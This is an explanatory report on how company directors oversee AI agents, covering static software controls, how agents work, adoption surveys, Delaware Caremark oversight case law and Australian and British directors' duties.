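# How company directors oversee AI systems, and whether frameworks built for fixed software suit AI agents

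## Boards, AI agents and oversight designed for fixed software

A board of directors governs a company. It appoints the chief executive, approves the strategy and the largest spending decisions, and supervises the executives who run the business. Directors have legal duties of care and oversight, and those duties extend to the software the company uses.

For most of the history of computing, business software followed rules that programmers had written, so companies tested a program, approved it and then left it largely alone. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal using tools and other systems. Agents fit the older pattern less easily because their behaviour can shift when the model, the tools or the data behind them change. Directors therefore have to judge whether methods designed for fixed software are adequate for agents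 and, if not, who should supply what is missing.

### What a board does and what reaches it

Management, meaning the chief executive and other executives, runs the company day to day. The board sets the company's direction and supervises management, and most directors hold no job in the company. The executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2025) analysed the proxy statements (sent to shareholders before the annual meeting) of 488 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The average board had 10.7 directors, of whom 9.2 were independent, and the chief executive was the only non-independent director on 65% of boards. Boards met an average of 7.1 times a year (median six), down from 8.1 (median seven) a decade earlier.

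In Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?*, Joe Griesedieck, a vice chairman at the consultancy, says boards meet less because work has shifted to committees, small groups of directors who study one subject in depth and report to the full board. Boards usually have at least three: an audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the controls behind them; a compensation committee, which handles executives' pay; and a nominating or governance committee, which finds new directors. Nearly half of the companies in the Russell 3000, a much broader American index, had three committees or fewer in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition* (2025). Audit committees in the S&P 500 met 8.1 times a year, somewhat more often than the full boards.

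Boards have not settled on where AI oversight belongs in this structure. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports in *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have assigned it to a specific committee, such as audit or governance. Some boards have set up science and technology committees instead, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025).

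Directors on any committee depend on what other people tell them. Management writes the papers they read before a meeting, and they may receive little between meetings. Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026) found that 53% of the directors surveyed did not often receive real-time data. To avoid relying on management's word alone, boards use independent assurance, which means checks by people who neither built nor run the controls. Internal auditors, who work for the company but ordinarily report to the audit committee, provide some of it, and an outside audit firm provides the rest.

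The board directs management mainly through its risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it has said the company will accept. Management turns this into policies, limits and approval procedures. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), a membership body, suggests in *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026) that a board may want different risk appetites for different technologies and audiences. For example, it may accept less risk from systems that deal with customers than from those that only staff use.

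Commonwealth Bank of Australia, one of the AICD's case studies, has several layers of oversight between its AI systems and its board. The directors hold the chief executive and the executive team accountable for AI. Risk committees inside each business unit may review individual models, a Model Risk Governance Committee supports their approval, and a separate AI Risk Committee challenges the riskier uses. A director at a company like this learns about a particular system only after several groups of managers have decided it merits attention.

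### How companies oversee a conventional program

A bank might use a program to calculate the interest it earns on its loans. Lending staff write the program's requirements, including the formula, the treatment of late payments and the rounding. Developers turn these into code, and testers run the code on cases whose right answers they already know. When the results match, a manager signs off and the program goes into use. After that, anyone who wants to change the code must file a request, have the new version tested and get it approved, a process called change control. Auditors review the controls once a year, and a summary goes to the audit committee, perhaps as one line in a table of systems with no significant findings.

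American audit rules allow the yearly step to be light. *AS 2201*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), governs audits of a company's internal control over financial reporting, and the auditor's opinion under it relates to a point in time. For fully automated controls, the standard permits benchmarking, in which the auditor tests a control once and treats the result as a baseline. In a later year, the auditor may conclude that the control remains effective without repeating the earlier tests of its operation, after confirming that the control has not changed since the baseline and that the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work.

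The rationale for benchmarking is that a fully automated control generally does not break down through human failure. Benchmarking works best for stable programs, especially purchased software whose vendor gives customers no access to the source code. The baseline eventually expires, though the PCAOB sets no fixed period. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) says three years is generally considered appropriate, with an earlier retest after any significant configuration change.

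This way of working rests on three assumptions:

- Written rules determine what the program does, so a tester who has covered the rules has covered most of the behaviour.
- People know about changes before they take effect, because each one passes through a request and an approval.
- A test result stays valid until such a change occurs, which is why an auditor can carry last year's result forward.

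These assumptions hold only approximately even for ordinary software, and the PCAOB allows for that. Its standard notes that an interest calculation may depend on a table of rates, so an error in the table makes the result wrong even though the code is unchanged. It also describes a control designed for files containing only positive amounts. The control stops working once credits appear in the file, even though nobody has changed the program.

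### How an AI agent works

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives one of the clearer accounts of what an agent consists of, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). At the centre is a model, usually a large language model: a program that developers have trained on large amounts of text and that generates new text in response to what it receives. Around the model sit:

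- instructions, in ordinary language, which set out the agent's role, its task and the limits on its behaviour;
- tools, which connect the model to other systems, such as a database, an email account or a payment service;
- permissions, which determine what each tool can reach and whether it can only read information or also change it;
- memory, which stores information from earlier interactions or from company records;
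- logs, which record what the agent did.

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to handle invoices from its suppliers. When an invoice arrives, the software around the model passes it to the model with instructions and a list of available tools. The model generates a plan and a first step, such as a request to look up the matching purchase order. The surrounding software checks that the agent has permission, runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then generates another step based on that result. If the order was for 90 units and the invoice is for 100, that step might be a search of the delivery records, an email to the supplier or a payment for 90. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as complete or a limit stops it. No programmer wrote this sequence of steps, and next month's invoice from the same supplier may produce a different one.

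The IMDA distinguishes an agent's action space, which is everything it can do given its tools, system access and permissions, from its autonomy, which is the degree to which it can decide how to proceed. An agent that can only search the company's own records has a small action space, even if it has complete freedom in how it searches. Computer-use agents have a very large action space because they operate a computer and browser by clicking and typing, so they can do almost anything a person could do on the same computer.

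An agent's autonomy depends on whether its instructions prescribe a detailed procedure or leave the method open, and on how closely people are involved. A person may approve every action, approve only significant or critical ones, or just observe and audit afterwards. The accounting firm KPMG, in *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026), describes a move from the "human in the loop", who approves a decision before it takes effect, to the "human on the loop", who watches the system and steps in when something exceeds its limits. According to the IMDA, most agents in companies are still hybrids, in which fixed rules govern some steps and the model governs others.

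The invoice example also shows how an agent differs from older kinds of software. A rule-based program would pay every invoice that matched its purchase order and reject the rest. Because developers code each rule, the AICD regards even extremely complicated programs of this kind as generally more predictable than AI systems. A predictive model trained on past invoices would estimate the probability that each new one was fraudulent, and a clerk or another program would act on that estimate. A chatbot could draft the email to the supplier, but the clerk would have to send it. An agent can look up the order, write and send the email, and make the payment. The chatbot and the agent may well run on the same language model but differ in the tools and permissions the company has added. An agent can therefore make a mistaken payment without anyone else acting, whereas a mistake in the chatbot's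 draft does no harm until a person uses it.

An agent's goal is the result that people assign to it, including the measure of its success. For example, a company might ask an agent to settle valid invoices on time and score it by the share paid by the due date. A constraint is a limit on what the agent may do in pursuing that goal, such as a rule that it may not pay an invoice above $10,000 without a person's approval. A guardrail is the technical or procedural control that enforces the constraint or detects a breach. For example, the payment system might reject any payment above $10,000 that lacks an approval code. If the company only writes the limit into the agent's instructions, it has a constraint but not much of a guardrail, because the instructions influence what the model generates but do not block a payment.

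Definitions of "guardrail" vary. The IMDA uses the term only for mechanisms that monitor and constrain behaviour before, during or after an action, and lists access controls and human approvals separately. The broader sense, which includes these, is more useful to a director, who needs to know whether anything enforces a limit.

### Static oversight is a matter of degree

Under a static oversight framework, a company approves a system once and reviews it at fixed intervals, assuming that it stays much the same in between. "Static" describes the method of oversight, not the type of software. A company can oversee an AI agent statically by approving it at launch and reviewing it annually, and it can oversee an ordinary payments program continuously by setting an alert for every failed transaction.

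Most real arrangements fall between these. Benchmarking under *AS 2201* is partly static because the auditor carries an old test result forward, but the auditor must also find evidence each time that the control has not changed. Agents vary too. An annual review has less to miss when an agent follows a detailed procedure, runs on a fixed version of its model and can only read data than when it has a browser, a payment account and a model that the vendor updates at will. Asking how much could change between two reviews before anyone noticed is therefore more informative than asking whether a framework is static.

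### How many companies use agents

In late 2025 the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney surveyed 419 directors, senior executives and other decision-makers about AI in Australian organisations. The AICD reports that 32.5% of organisations used agentic AI (systems of one or more agents) and a further 12.9% planned to adopt it. Reported uses included IT and security (35.6%), marketing and sales (34.5%) and back-office work (31.6%). These are presumably percentages of the organisations using agentic AI, since two of them exceed 32.5%.

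Other surveys give figures well above and well below this one. According to the AICD, Deloitte found in 2026 that 23% of businesses used agentic AI at least moderately, and that this share could reach 74% within two years. The accounting firm EY (2025) reported that only 14% of senior leaders said the technology was fully implemented in their organisation. About half of respondents to its US AI Pulse Survey said they were using agentic AI, but EY itself doubted this because the term "now encompasses almost everything". The highest figures come from two studies cited in the Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI*. In a McKinsey study of 200 top executives in Asia, Europe and North America, more than 80% reported at least pilot projects. In an international study, 60% of Australian respondents were already deploying agents, almost double the Sydney figure.

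Much of the spread comes from whether each survey counted a pilot, a single use or a full implementation. The Sydney survey is the most useful for a board because its threshold is low and clear and its sample is known, though it covers one country and relies on what respondents knew. The AICD warns that vendors increasingly build AI into products that companies already use, sometimes without clear disclosure. A company may therefore be using an agent that no director or executive would think to report.

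There are three positions on how boards should respond to AI agents. The first is that directors' existing duties and the company's existing risk frameworks are enough if boards apply them to agents with care. The AICD's guidance largely takes this position. The second is that frameworks designed for fixed software fail for agents. The Governance Institute of Australia agrees at least that AI governance needs to change for agents. The third is that boards cannot oversee agents alone, even with a better framework, because part-time directors who meet every month or two cannot follow systems that act continuously.

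## What Delaware law asks of directors

American company law is mostly state law, and the state where a company incorporates sets its directors' duties, wherever its offices are. Most large American public companies incorporate in Delaware. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury, hears disputes about those duties, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court. Other states compete for these companies and, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026), have argued that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors.

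Delaware directors owe their company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Loyalty includes acting in good faith for the company's benefit. The Delaware courts treat a breach of the oversight duty as a breach of loyalty rather than care, which makes it much harder to prove.

### How the courts built the oversight duty

In 1994 federal prosecutors accused Caremark International, a healthcare company, of paying doctors to send it patients. The case cost the company about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the payments, and the two sides settled. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery found the shareholders' claim weak and approved the settlement as fair. A 1963 Delaware Supreme Court ruling had let directors trust their employees until something gave them cause for suspicion. Allen wrote that directors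 must also try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them, even when nothing looks wrong. But he set a high bar for liability. *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, quotes him as calling a claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his standard ten years later in Stone v. Ritter. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to file reports of suspicious transactions that federal law required. Shareholders argued that the board must have lacked proper controls. The court upheld the dismissal of their claim because the bank did have a compliance system, and the staff's failure to use it properly did not show bad faith by the directors. Its opinion gave the Caremark claim its present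 form, in which directors can fail in two ways:

- They make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting risks to the board.
- They set one up but then consciously fail to monitor it, or knowingly ignore the red flags it produces.

In either case, the directors must have known that they were not doing their job.

For years afterwards, judges dismissed almost all Caremark claims at an early stage. That began to change in 2019 with Marchand v. Barnhill, a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries, whose products had been contaminated with listeria and killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no procedure requiring management to report on it. Blue Bell's managers ran safety programmes in the factories, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Food safety was "mission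 critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board needed its own way of monitoring it. Marchand made it easier to bring a claim that a board had no system for monitoring a risk central to the business.

The first Boeing ruling applied this to a far larger company. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and investigators traced them to problems with flight-control software. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the shareholders' claims. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular safety reports. Zurn also accepted that the directors had ignored the first crash, which was a red flag. The ruling showed that a board could fail in both ways at once, even when the company's engineers and managers worked on safety every day.

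In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the oversight duty to officers, the senior executives who run parts of the company. McDonald's shareholders alleged that its global head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster allowed the claim to proceed, holding that officers must watch for red flags in the areas they run and report them upwards. In a second ruling that year, he dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem. Courts presume that directors act loyally when they decide how to respond to a red flag, and a poor choice does not rebut that presumption.

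### Why careless directors are rarely liable

Delaware lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter, or founding document. The clause frees directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, but it cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies have one, so their shareholders cannot recover damages from directors by proving only that they were careless. In some other countries, directors can be liable for negligence.

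The clause can end a case before trial. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick dismissed a claim about a biotech company's abandoned share offering, partly because the shareholder had not alleged facts suggesting that each director acted in bad faith. Since 2022 companies have also been able to protect some senior officers, but not against claims brought on the company's behalf, which include most Caremark claims.

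These are called derivative claims. The right to sue belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder who sues without asking the board first must show that asking would have been futile, for instance because most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. The shareholder must show this with specific facts before questioning any witnesses, and those facts usually come from minutes and board papers that the company has handed over on request.

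Few claims get past this stage, and fewer reach trial. A claim by shareholders of Meta, the owner of Facebook, over its handling of users' data reached trial in July 2025, but the parties settled for $190 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The Blue Bell case became the first to complete a trial, in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony had raised doubts about whether the company had a working reporting system.

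Judges also distinguish legal compliance from business risk. Companies make money by taking risks, and under the business judgment rule, courts do not reconsider a board's honest and informed commercial decisions when they turn out badly. Directors have no such freedom to break the law. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, quotes an earlier judge's summary: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." According to a 2022 opinion she also cites, no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though an extreme case was conceivable.

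The law is sometimes unclear. On 30 October 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims against the directors of Illumina, a biotechnology company that had completed an acquisition while European and American regulators were trying to stop it. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026) explains that the directors had extensive legal advice and believed the European regulator lacked jurisdiction, a view that Europe's highest court later upheld. The judge treated their decision as a business judgment about an uncertain legal risk. A board that takes proper advice before deploying AI where the law is unsettled could probably make a similar argument.

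### The Boeing ruling of August 2026

After the 737 MAX crashes, the shareholders' suit settled for $237.5 million, which went to Boeing, and the company agreed to reform its board. It created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the roles of chief executive and chair. A new internal safety organisation reported to the committee and to the chief engineer.

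The directors used these arrangements regularly. The board met at least every two months and discussed airplane safety each time. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received a register of safety risks, reports on incidents involving aircraft in service, and updates on a channel through which employees could raise concerns. The company aimed to tell directors about significant incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The audit committee monitored compliance with aviation rules and received an annual report on the main compliance risks.

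On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug's four retaining bolts so they could replace some defective rivets, and had not put the bolts back. Nobody had inspected the work or recorded the removal. A later audit by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance.

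Three public pension funds sued 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers. The board clearly had a reporting system, so the funds argued that it had ignored the system's reports. They spent 95 pages of their complaint on reports that had gone to the board and its committees, and treated nearly every one as a red flag. They also alleged that the directors had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully.

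Zurn, who had since joined the Delaware Supreme Court but returned to the Court of Chancery for this case, dismissed all the claims. A warning is a red flag, she held, only if it shows so clearly that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The warning must have reached the directors, and it must concern misconduct similar to whatever caused the harm. She found that the reports fell short for different reasons:

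- Inexperienced workers, defects in suppliers' parts and work done out of sequence were business risks, and the board could decide how to manage them.
- Two annual reports mentioned FAA letters and notices, but the plaintiffs had not shown that the directors knew these concerned missing records of removed parts.
- Some workers were certifying production steps incorrectly. The 2023 compliance report admitted that the company's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Management was still investigating causes and training staff, however, so Zurn saw a problem that management was working on, with no need for the board to step in.
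- Debris left in aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools and alleged retaliation against inspectors could all threaten safety, but the plaintiffs had not connected any of them to the door plug.

At most, these were "yellow flags". Zurn agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She worried that the plaintiffs' approach would turn thorough reporting into evidence against the directors who received it. The argument about production targets also failed, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the targets broke any law and the board's papers showed that management postponed them when problems arose.

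Law firms disagree about how much the ruling changes. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, present it as an application of settled principles, though their firm defended Boeing. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, see a narrower view of liability than in other recent cases. The court's treatment of the certification problem supports the second reading. Boeing's rate of noncompliance had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023, and a less deferential judge might have asked why three years without progress did not call for board action.

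### Claims that have survived

After the pharmaceutical company Teligent went bankrupt, the administrator of its bankruptcy plan sued former directors and officers, alleging that they had failed to set up and maintain systems to oversee compliance with US Food and Drug Administration rules. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery allowed most of the case, Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner, to proceed, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*.

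Compliance with medicines rules was as central to Teligent as airplane safety was to Boeing. Boeing's directors had a reporting system and the dispute was over their response to its reports, but the alleged failure at Teligent was more basic because its directors lacked adequate systems. The administrator could also sue more easily because he was acting for the company itself and did not have to show that asking the board to sue would be futile. Ekiner and Felger (2025), in *Post-Bankruptcy Regulatory Compliance Claims Against Corporate Officers Stand after 'Caremark' Claim Challenge*, add that a plan administrator has better information than an ordinary shareholder. Directors may therefore be more exposed when a failure of oversight bankrupts the company than when the company survives it.

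A working reporting system does not protect directors who respond in bad faith to what they learn from it. In Brewer v. Turner, another 2025 case, the directors of Regions Bank knew about unlawful practices but took a year and a half to end them. According to Yim and colleagues, McCormick inferred that they had delayed to give the bank time to plan how to replace the lost revenue. She also held that a whistleblower's complaint could be a red flag, and that several warnings could together amount to one even if none did alone. This is hard to reconcile with the tone of the 2026 Boeing ruling, but the important difference is that Boeing's directors received reports of efforts to fix the problems, while those at Regions had apparently chosen to let the unlawful practices continue for a time.

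### Lawsuits about AI

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis wrote in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (May 2026) that no Delaware court had yet decided a Caremark claim based on a failure to oversee AI risk. The Court of Chancery had come close in 2024, when a shareholder of a telecommunications company alleged that the company had failed to stop its parent from centralising customer data to train AI. The judge dismissed the complaint because the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to sue would be futile (Law360, *Delaware vice chancellor shareholder does not show presuit demand was futile*, 2024).

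Shareholders have since brought at least two other cases involving AI. One is a derivative suit in a federal court in California against the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that directors allegedly ignored red flags about misleading the public and unlawfully training AI models on creative works, images and voiceprints. Alphabet is a Delaware company, so the federal court will probably apply Delaware law on directors' duties. The other is a suit against Oracle's board in the Court of Chancery. *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks* (Corso, 2026) reported on 4 December that an investor had accused Oracle's leaders of concealing the risks of its data centre construction and overrating the near-term value of the spending. The dispute is mainly about the investment and the company's disclosures.

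Neither suit is about a company losing control of an AI agent in its own operations. As of early December 2026, no Delaware court appears to have decided a Caremark claim about AI oversight, so anyone explaining how the test applies to agents has to reason from the older cases.

### Applying the test to an AI agent

An agent that pays suppliers' invoices, like the manufacturer's in the previous section, could lose money through mistaken payments. That is mostly a business risk, which the courts would leave the board to manage. Suppose instead that a bank uses an agent to review transactions that may involve money laundering, and the agent either closes each case or prepares a report for the authorities. Federal law requires banks to report suspicious transactions, so the bank may break the law each time the agent wrongly closes a case, which could happen thousands of times. AmSouth's failure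 to report such transactions led to Stone v. Ritter.

The bank's agent is therefore much more likely to be mission-critical, even if the invoice agent has more freedom in how it works. The question under Marchand is whether the agent's failure would damage something central to the company, especially its compliance with the law or the safety of its customers. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, similarly argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI becomes critical when a company depends on it to meet its regulatory obligations, such as detecting money laundering.

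The bank's directors would need a reporting system through which they regularly learn how the agent performs. They could make a committee responsible for it, name an executive who answers for it, schedule reports and provide a faster route for serious incidents. Checks by the technology team would not be enough if nothing reached the board, just as Blue Bell's factory procedures were not. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* likewise says that a patchwork of operational oversight of AI does not satisfy Caremark, and that the board needs a view of AI risk across the whole company.

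Under the Delaware cases, directors decide the details of oversight. No Delaware ruling requires them to monitor an agent continuously or to reassess it whenever its model changes. An annual review could satisfy the oversight duty if the directors honestly believed it was adequate, even if experts would consider it far too infrequent. Courts assess whether directors made a good-faith effort, so Delaware law does little to settle whether a static oversight framework suits agents. Commentators disagree about whether the resulting liability is too weak or too broad.

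If the bank's audit committee reads that the agent's error rate has exceeded its target and that management is retesting it, that is probably a yellow flag after the 2026 Boeing ruling. It might remain one for several quarters if management kept working on the problem. If the regulator instead tells the board that the agent has been closing cases the bank had to report, that is a red flag, because it is a clear warning of illegality. Directors who then leave the agent running because human reviewers would cost more are putting money first, as at Regions Bank. A report that the agent had exposed customers' personal data would matter for other reasons, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about missed money-laundering reports because the misconduct is different.

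Plaintiffs must show that directors knew what a warning was about. Boeing's directors had heard about FAA letters and notices, but the plaintiffs could not show that they knew what these were about. A vague report that "regulators have asked about our AI systems" might likewise protect a board better than a precise one. But a board that arranged never to receive precise information about a central risk could face a claim that it had made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system.

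### Matera's argument about evidence

Companies increasingly use AI for the monitoring itself, such as screening payments, looking for fraud or sorting internal complaints. The software then influences which problems the directors hear about. Matera argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that this does not change the legal standard. Directors are still liable only for bad faith, they do not need to understand how a model works, and they cannot have consciously ignored a warning that the software never produced.

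In Matera's view, the evidence of good faith changes. A court would ask how the company designed and tested its monitoring software, who was responsible for it, how often anyone reviewed its performance and whether staff had a reliable way to report problems. Delaware law allows directors to rely in good faith on experts, managers and vendors, but he thinks they must reconsider that reliance periodically. Minutes showing that they questioned the software's performance would help them, while adopting it and never returning to the subject would count against them.

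He also describes "second-order red flags", which are signs that the monitoring system itself may be failing and which boards may overlook. For example, the number of alerts might stay suspiciously steady while the business changes, or the software might report no problems while regulators and whistleblowers report several. Such signs are particularly useful when the software is opaque. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that it is often hard to tell which inputs determined an AI system's decision or why a model behaved as it did. A board can still compare the system's results with what regulators and whistleblowers report.

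Matera's main point, that directors must make a good-faith effort and keep a record of it, fits the cases. But he cites Stone v. Ritter as a case in which liability depended on a failure to respond to repeated violations, when the court found no liability. His essay, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in March 2026, also predates the second Boeing ruling. Zurn's reasoning suggests that signs of a failing monitoring system would rarely support a claim while management was investigating them, but would matter more if the directors understood them and did nothing.

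Officers may face more risk than directors because they work more closely with the software. Matera expects the McDonald's ruling to require officers responsible for compliance, technology, risk or data to pass credible warnings upwards. If an engineer at the bank told the chief compliance officer that the agent was closing cases it should have reported, and the officer kept this from the board, the officer would have ignored a red flag that the directors never saw.

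## Directors' duties in Australia, Britain and the European Union

Directors of a Delaware company who never ask how an AI agent is performing are liable only if they acted in bad faith. Australian and British courts compare what a director did with what a reasonable person in the same role would have done, so a director can fail the test even after honestly believing that all was well.

Under a standard of reasonable care, a claimant suing directors who asked nothing about an AI system need only show that a careful director would have asked, not that these directors knew they were neglecting their job. A Delaware company can remove this risk with a clause in its charter, but section 199A of Australia's Corporations Act and section 232 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 prevent a company from exempting its directors from liability to it for negligence.

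Directors can usually exercise reasonable care while leaving the details of an agent's work to management, if they receive regular reports on that work and nothing in them looks wrong. Directors who never found out the company was using the agent are more exposed to liability, because they had no means of noticing a problem.

### Section 180 and the regulator's view of AI

Section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors and other officers to act with reasonable care and diligence. According to the court summary in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)* (2026), a judge asks what care a reasonable person would have taken in the same office, with the same responsibilities, in a company in the same circumstances.

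The regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can sue directors for breaching this duty and ask the Federal Court to impose financial penalties or ban them from managing companies. A case therefore does not depend on a shareholder overcoming the obstacles that stop most claims in Delaware.

*Beware the gap* (ASIC Report 798, 2024) says that directors' duty of care extends to "the adoption, deployment and use of AI". Directors should know that their company uses AI, how far they themselves rely on AI-generated information, and what risks are reasonably foreseeable. This is the regulator's reading of the general duty in section 180, which no Australian court appears to have applied to a board's oversight of an AI system.

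The report also shows why directors may find this difficult. ASIC examined 624 uses of AI that affected consumers at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers, as they stood in December 2023. Some companies needed extra time to list their uses, and one discovered that models were missing from its register. Another used a model to predict whether borrowers would default. About ten months after launch, a senior committee learned from an internal report that the model was a "black box" and that nobody had a process for monitoring it. The company kept using it for several more months. Such a report would give directors good reason to ask questions, but they might not see it, because some companies reported to their boards on AI risk only occasionally or not at all.

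ASIC expected Parliament to add mandatory rules for high-risk AI. The government has since changed course, according to *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture by the Chief Justice of New South Wales (Bell, 2026). Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies largely on existing laws that apply to any technology. Directors' general duty in section 180 therefore has to cover AI agents without any detailed rules about them.

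### The cyber-security precedent

An Australian court has already applied general duties to a new technology risk. RI Advice, a financial advice business, suffered cyber attacks through the firms that gave advice under its licence. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RI Advice Group Pty Ltd*, the judge, Rofe (2022), declared that RI Advice had broken two general conditions that section 912A imposes on licensed financial businesses. Mallesons' *New era of cybersecurity regulatory action* explains that the company had failed to do everything necessary to provide its services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", and that it lacked adequate risk management systems. Neither condition mentions cyber security, and LSJ's *Application of s 912A(1) Corporations Act and cybersecurity obligations* notes that Australian legislation set no prescriptive standards for it.

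ASIC could argue in the same way that an insurer with a badly supervised agent lacks adequate risk management. It has since gone further on cyber security. In February 2026 the Federal Court decided *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited* (Derrington, 2026), in which the company admitted its breaches and agreed to a penalty. Tewari, in *First ASIC penalty for cybersecurity failures*, identifies the penalty as the first of its kind.

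RI Advice is a limited precedent for directors, though. The company admitted breaking the law, so the difficult points were not tested in court, and section 912A applies to licensed financial businesses rather than to their directors. ASIC can sometimes pursue directors by showing that the company broke the law, or was likely to, and then arguing that they should have taken steps to prevent it. Lawyers call this a "stepping stones" case. Bell notes that the company's circumstances under section 180 include its actual and potential breaches of the law, so an agent that repeatedly breaks consumer law could create legal risk for the directors as well as the company.

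### ASIC v Bekier

The most detailed recent ruling on section 180 concerns Star Entertainment, a casino company whose biggest customers included junket operators, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to casinos. Junkets carried a known risk of money laundering. The largest operator, Suncity, had a turnover at Star of about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). In December 2022 ASIC sued all seven non-executive directors and four executives. Two of the executives admitted breaches before the trial.

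ASIC's case against the non-executives centred on two decisions to raise junket operators' credit limits, in November 2017 and February 2018. It argued that the directors should have used them to question whether Star ought to deal with these customers at all. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Star Decision* describes what the directors had in front of them:

- An independent report in December 2016 had found Star's systems for managing money-laundering risk adequate, and a review by the financial crime regulator in 2017 had also gone well.
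- A 235-page board pack from December 2017 contained a background check on one operator. It noted that Chinese authorities had reportedly detained him in 2012 over alleged money laundering, but the paper on him did not draw attention to this.
- In May 2018 KPMG found serious weaknesses in how Star vetted junkets. The directors received only a summary, which left them out.
- A long paper in 2019 referred only subtly to compliance "concerns" about Suncity's private gaming room, and other documents misinformed the board.

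Justice Michael Lee dismissed the claims against the non-executives in March 2026. He held that directors may rely on management's information and advice without checking it, unless they know of facts that make reliance unreasonable, or would know of them if they took ordinary care. They must inquire if something has made them suspicious, or would have made a prudent director suspicious. He thought parts of ASIC's case relied on hindsight. According to Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, he also found that ASIC had sometimes overstated the threat to Star or proposed more drastic steps than a reasonable director would have taken.

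ASIC also had difficulty because it accused the executives of hiding information from the board while accusing the board of failing to act on the risk. According to the court's summary, as Dundas Lawyers reproduce it, a judge cannot blame officers for omitting steps that a reasonable person would have taken only with information the officers did not have. So if a director asked nothing about an AI agent, ASIC must show that what the director knew, or should have known, called for a question, and not only that asking would have exposed the problem.

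The two remaining executives lost on most points. Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, had failed to deal properly with KPMG's findings and with the risks from Suncity. Paula Martin, who was company secretary and chief legal and risk officer, knew of a report linking Suncity to criminal enterprises but did not tell the board, and she had removed information about Suncity from a draft board paper. Both had mishandled the use of Chinese bank cards for gambling, which Star had disguised from its bank as spending on hotels and entertainment. Telling the chief executive was not enough for Martin, because she also reported to the chair.

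Bekier invoked Australia's business judgment rule, but the defence failed for the junket claims because he said he had not turned his mind to the matter. The rule protects a decision, including a decision to do nothing, but a director who never considered the question has made no decision to protect. The same reasoning would apply to a director who never thought about an AI agent.

In June 2026 the court ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years, while Martin received a A$400,000 penalty and a seven-year ban (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, *ASIC v Bekier*, 2026). Both executives have appealed, according to Mallesons, but ASIC has accepted the result for the non-executives.

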